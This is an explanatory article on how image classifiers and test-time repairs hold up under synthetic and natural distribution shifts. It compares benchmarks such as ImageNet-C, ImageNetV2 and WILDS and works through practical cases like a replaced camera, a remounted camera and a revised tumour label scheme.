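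MNIST is even simpler, because each digit sits alone near the middle of a black square and a classifier never has to separate it from a stamp or a coffee stain. Even a plain background can affect a repair. When Burns and Steinhardt covered the outer three quarters of each CIFAR-10 image with a black border, the unrepaired network still scored 65.0%, but new normalisation statistics lowered this to 52.5%. The normalisation layers average over all positions, so the border distorted the scale of the centre. A scanner that adds a dark frame could cause the same problem. A test on MNIST would probably miss it, because the background is already black and a narrow black border changes almost nothing.

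In Kauschke and Lehmann's streams, correct labels also arrive immediately after each batch. On MNIST-transfer with the fully connected network, the patch recovered in 5.9 batches and full updating in 28.2, almost five times as long. If every label came ten batches late, the times would be 15.9 and 38.2, and the patch would be only 2.4 times as fast. Wrong labels would also lower measured accuracy. If clerks mislabel 5% of digits at random, a network that is right 95% of the time appears to be right about 90% of the time.

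Most of these streams also change abruptly and never change back. A tester can make an MNIST stream more realistic without much work:

1. Combine two changes, such as speckles and a surplus of 1s, and also run each one alone.
2. Draw the class shares of each batch from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. Maharana and colleagues describe a protocol that does this. A small value of its parameter δ gives batches dominated by one digit.
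3. Increase the damage gradually, remove it, and bring it back at irregular intervals.
4. Release the labels several batches late and replace a few with plausible mistakes, such as 7 for 1.
5. Paste the digits onto photographs of real envelopes.

Such a stream still contains only the problems that the tester thought of.

### Where natural shifts come from

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the dataset contains only unmodified images.

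One way to study real change is to collect a dataset again. ImageNetV2 was an attempt to repeat the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. A standard 50-layer residual network scores 76% on the original and 63% on the new set, although people do about equally well on both. Part of the drop may come from biases in how the images were selected. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that correcting for these biases shrinks the drop to 3.6%.

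WILDS instead splits existing datasets by where, when or how someone collected the images, and tests on groups that are missing from training. Its datasets include:

- **Camelyon17:** tissue scans from 43 patients at five hospitals, according to *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025).
- **FMoW:** satellite photographs from different regions and years. Pouget and colleagues describe the standard training set as 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013.
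- **iWildCam:** photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) notes that the camera sites differ in angle, lighting, background and vegetation.
- **RxRx1:** images of cells from 51 runs of the same experiment, with separate runs for training and testing.

Wild-Time, a benchmark from 2022, splits data by date, so a model trains on earlier examples and then classifies later ones. One of its datasets contains portraits from American school yearbooks going back to 1930, in which hairstyles, clothes and photographic quality change over the decades.

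These datasets are closer to real use, but failures on them are harder to explain. If a classifier fails at a new iWildCam site, the cause could be the camera angle, the vegetation or a different mix of animals.

Natural images can also be selected in a very artificial way. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one residual network misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that, among models slightly more accurate than that network, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. So some of the dataset's difficulty comes from using that particular network to select the photographs.

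### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 natural and synthetic conditions to see whether models that are robust to synthetic shifts are also robust to natural ones. Plain accuracy can be misleading in this comparison because a better model usually does better on every test.

In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images. Another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only five. To separate robustness from general quality, they fit a curve β to 78 ordinary models. It predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. The model's effective robustness is then

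ρ = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test get 68% on the shifted one, and those with 90% get 80%. The first model's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

Effective robustness (ρ) alone is not enough to choose an intervention. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that an intervention causes. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for 50-layer residual networks, this training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points. The gap between easy and hard frames narrowed mostly because the models did worse on the easy ones.

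Synthetic tests were weak predictors of natural robustness. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural results better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them didn't give models much effective robustness on newly collected datasets. Training on far more data sometimes helped, though the best such model only reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

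None of these models changed its weights or statistics after seeing the shifted images, whereas most repairs learn from the target data. Even if a fixed model's resistance to artificial noise predicts little about its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a repair that adapts to noise could also adapt to a natural shift. The study doesn't settle this, because Taori and colleagues describe adaptation as a complementary approach and leave it for others to test.

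### Real blur, paintings and shop fronts

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that synthetic tests are more useful than this suggests. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every type of intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blur.

They also built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on images altered by two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised a residual network's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes went from 92.1% to 92.0%. AugMix combines simple changes to the pixels, and DeepAugment passes images through a second network whose weights have been deliberately altered. Neither method imitates embroidery, so the benefit extended to kinds of change that were not used in training. Taori and colleagues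 found that combining the two methods gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

The benefit didn't extend to every natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on North American shop fronts and tested them on French ones. The error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best training method only reduced it to 55.4%. They suggest that altered training images mainly help when textures and small details change, and do little when the buildings look different. The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest, because neither ImageNetV2 nor the French shop fronts differ from the training images mainly in texture.

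More recent evidence is also mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) studied networks that outline objects in street scenes. Their average performance under synthetic corruptions correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. However, it compares raw performance, and better networks tend to do better on both tests, an influence that effective robustness is designed to remove.

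The results for individual corruptions support this doubt. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a strong correlation with ACDC for artificial snow but only weak ones for artificial fog and brightness, although ACDC contains real fog and large changes in light. If each corruption predicted real performance because it resembled its real counterpart, the correlation for fog should have been stronger.

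Training on synthetic images can still help. *CNS-Bench* (2025) retrained a residual network on equal parts synthetic and ImageNet images. Accuracy rose on a real shifted dataset without falling significantly on ImageNet.

### The same repair on both kinds of shift

The most useful evidence for an owner comes from applying one repair to the same starting network under both synthetic and natural shift. Burns and Steinhardt did this in 2021 by giving a 50-layer residual network new normalisation statistics. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compared many more methods in 2026, all on the same CLIP model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no repair. The natural result is for ImageNetV2 alone in the first row, and an average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches in the other rows.

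| Repair | Network | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New normalisation statistics | Residual | +8.8 | −2.3 |
| TENT | CLIP | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| SAR | CLIP | +6.1 | +0.3 |
| DeYO | CLIP | +9.5 | +0.7 |
| BATCLIP | CLIP | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| OnZeta | CLIP | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| TPT | CLIP | 0.0 | +2.7 |
| TPS | CLIP | +1.9 | +5.8 |
| R-TPT | CLIP | −21.0 | +2.4 |

The methods that adjust normalisation weights (TENT, SAR, DeYO and BATCLIP) gain little on natural shifts, even where they gain a lot on corrupted images. TPS, which adjusts the stored features for each class name, shows the opposite pattern. R-TPT, a variant of TPT designed to resist adversarial images, helps on natural shifts but severely reduces accuracy on corrupted images.

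The CLIP study reports averages on ImageNet-C and on natural shifts for 26 methods. When the methods are ranked by each average, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.02, so choosing among them for natural shifts by their rank on ImageNet-C would have been little better than choosing at random. Many of the methods are variants of one another, so they are not 26 independent pieces of evidence.

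Normalisation layers can correct the shifted activations that noise and blur cause. But a painting of a dog also differs from a photograph in shape and style, and rescaling activations can't do much about those differences.

Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 because training usually crops and flips images at random, so the stored statistics describe altered images, while the new ones came from unaltered test images. The same repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10, from 94.8% to 92.8%, although nothing had shifted. Burns and Steinhardt prevented the drop by applying the training alterations while they measured the new statistics, then classifying the unaltered images. This is worth trying on any network that uses batch normalisation, since it takes almost no extra work.

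The CLIP gains also depend on settings. Changing only the learning rate moved TPT's accuracy by up to 5.3 points and TPS's by up to 7.1, more than either method gained on average. Results can also differ so much between natural shifts that a result on one doesn't reliably predict the result on another. BCA, a method that updates its estimates of the classes as images arrive, gained 8.2 points on ImageNet-A and lost 10.3 on sketches.

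Some repairs help on natural shifts as well as synthetic corruptions. *AcTTA* (2026) reports gains on both from making the network's activation functions adjustable during use. Adding it to TENT lowered the error rate from 66.1% to 59.3% on ImageNet-A and from 49.0% to 47.2% on ImageNet-R. These gains are over TENT alone, so they don't show how much the combination improves on an unrepaired network.

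Repairs that use labels have a better chance of carrying over from synthetic to real shifts, because labels correct the model whatever the cause of the shift. Lee and colleagues found, for example, that retraining the best part of a network beat retraining all of it on both CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) reports tests on corruptions, renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, using a few labels requested during use. When each update had only one label, changing just the last layer was most stable, while changing middle or later layers often did harm. This suggests that the advice to retrain early layers after an appearance shift may not hold when labels arrive one at a time.

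The choice of starting network can matter more than the repair. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that networks pretrained on a large general dataset beat networks trained from scratch on all three WILDS datasets it used. Averaged over four architectures, the lead was 16 points on iWildCam, 22 on FMoW and 9 on Camelyon17. Few repairs in the table gain nearly as much, so a pretrained replacement is at least worth considering for anyone repairing a network trained from scratch.

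### A new camera

Appearance tests represent real conditions best, because dirt, poor focus and sensor noise affect images in roughly the same way as their synthetic versions. But real changes can be much milder. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their shop-front classifier on pictures from an older Street View camera, keeping the country and year the same, and the change of camera had little effect. The error rate rose from 27.2% to 28.6%, slightly more than the difference of about 1.2 points that could arise by chance with 10,000 images in each test set. By contrast, Maharana and colleagues list an error rate of 43.5% for an unrepaired network at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C.

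Published gains at the highest severity therefore poorly predict how much a repair will help an owner who has just replaced a camera. Results at mild severities are more relevant, and some repairs make the classifier slightly worse at those severities. *CNS-Bench* reports that the ranking of models can change with severity, even for a single corruption such as reduced contrast.

Other appearance shifts are worse than the standard corruptions. On ACDC, every adaptation method in the survey by Maharana and colleagues did worst at night, when the light changes what is visible. The shift in Camelyon17 comes from differences in how hospitals prepare tissue as well as from new equipment. Artificial speckles and blur are a reasonable stand-in for the dirty scanner in the mail room if the tester matches their strength to a few real scans.

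### A remounted camera

Feeding envelopes into a scanner upside down rotates the images exactly as in MNIST-flip, and rotating them back works just as well. A camera above a flat conveyor belt is nearly as simple a case. All the images share one angle in both cases, so Rotated MNIST with a single angle models them better than MNIST-rotate does.

Moving a camera to a new position reveals other sides of solid objects, hides parts that used to be visible and brings in new background. Rotating the pixels can't restore what is no longer in view.

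Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on photographs of clothes seen mostly from the side or back. Its average precision (a score for images that can have several labels) was 77.6 on similar pictures. It fell to 63.2 when the clothes were worn but seen from another viewpoint, and to 50.5 when nobody was wearing them. Altering the training images raised the score for unworn clothes to 58.4 at best, whereas pretraining on a larger set of photographs raised it to 63.0.

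None of these datasets isolates the effect of remounting a camera. iWildCam comes closest, but its sites also differ in lighting and surroundings. Results on rotated digits carry over well to flat documents but poorly to most other scenes. An owner with a remounted camera can learn more by photographing 100 familiar objects from the new position.

### A revised label scheme

The tests that change labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the least realistic. CIFAR-Flip pairs every old class with one new class, but real label revisions usually affect only a few classes, splitting and merging them.

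In 2021 the World Health Organization revised its classification of brain tumours. Some tumours that pathologists had called glioblastomas became grade 4 astrocytomas because they carry a mutation in an IDH gene. Others that had looked like lower-grade astrocytomas became glioblastomas because of different genetic findings. The tissue looks the same, but a lookup table can't translate the old labels because one old class now maps to two new ones. The owner of a tumour classifier would need genetic results for a labelled sample. Even then, retraining the last layer works only if the mutation leaves visible traces in the tissue and the network's features capture them.

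Label schemes can also differ without any formal revision. One of the natural tests that Taori and colleagues used takes its categories from a collection of YouTube videos, and these don't match ImageNet's well. Standard accuracy accounted for 83% of the variation in shifted accuracy between ordinary models on the YouTube frames, compared with 95% to 100% on three other newly collected datasets. Taori and colleagues think the mismatched categories are a likely reason, though the test set is also small.

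The high accuracies on CIFAR-Flip therefore show only what a repair can do under the easiest kind of relabelling, but repairs after real revisions also need labels.
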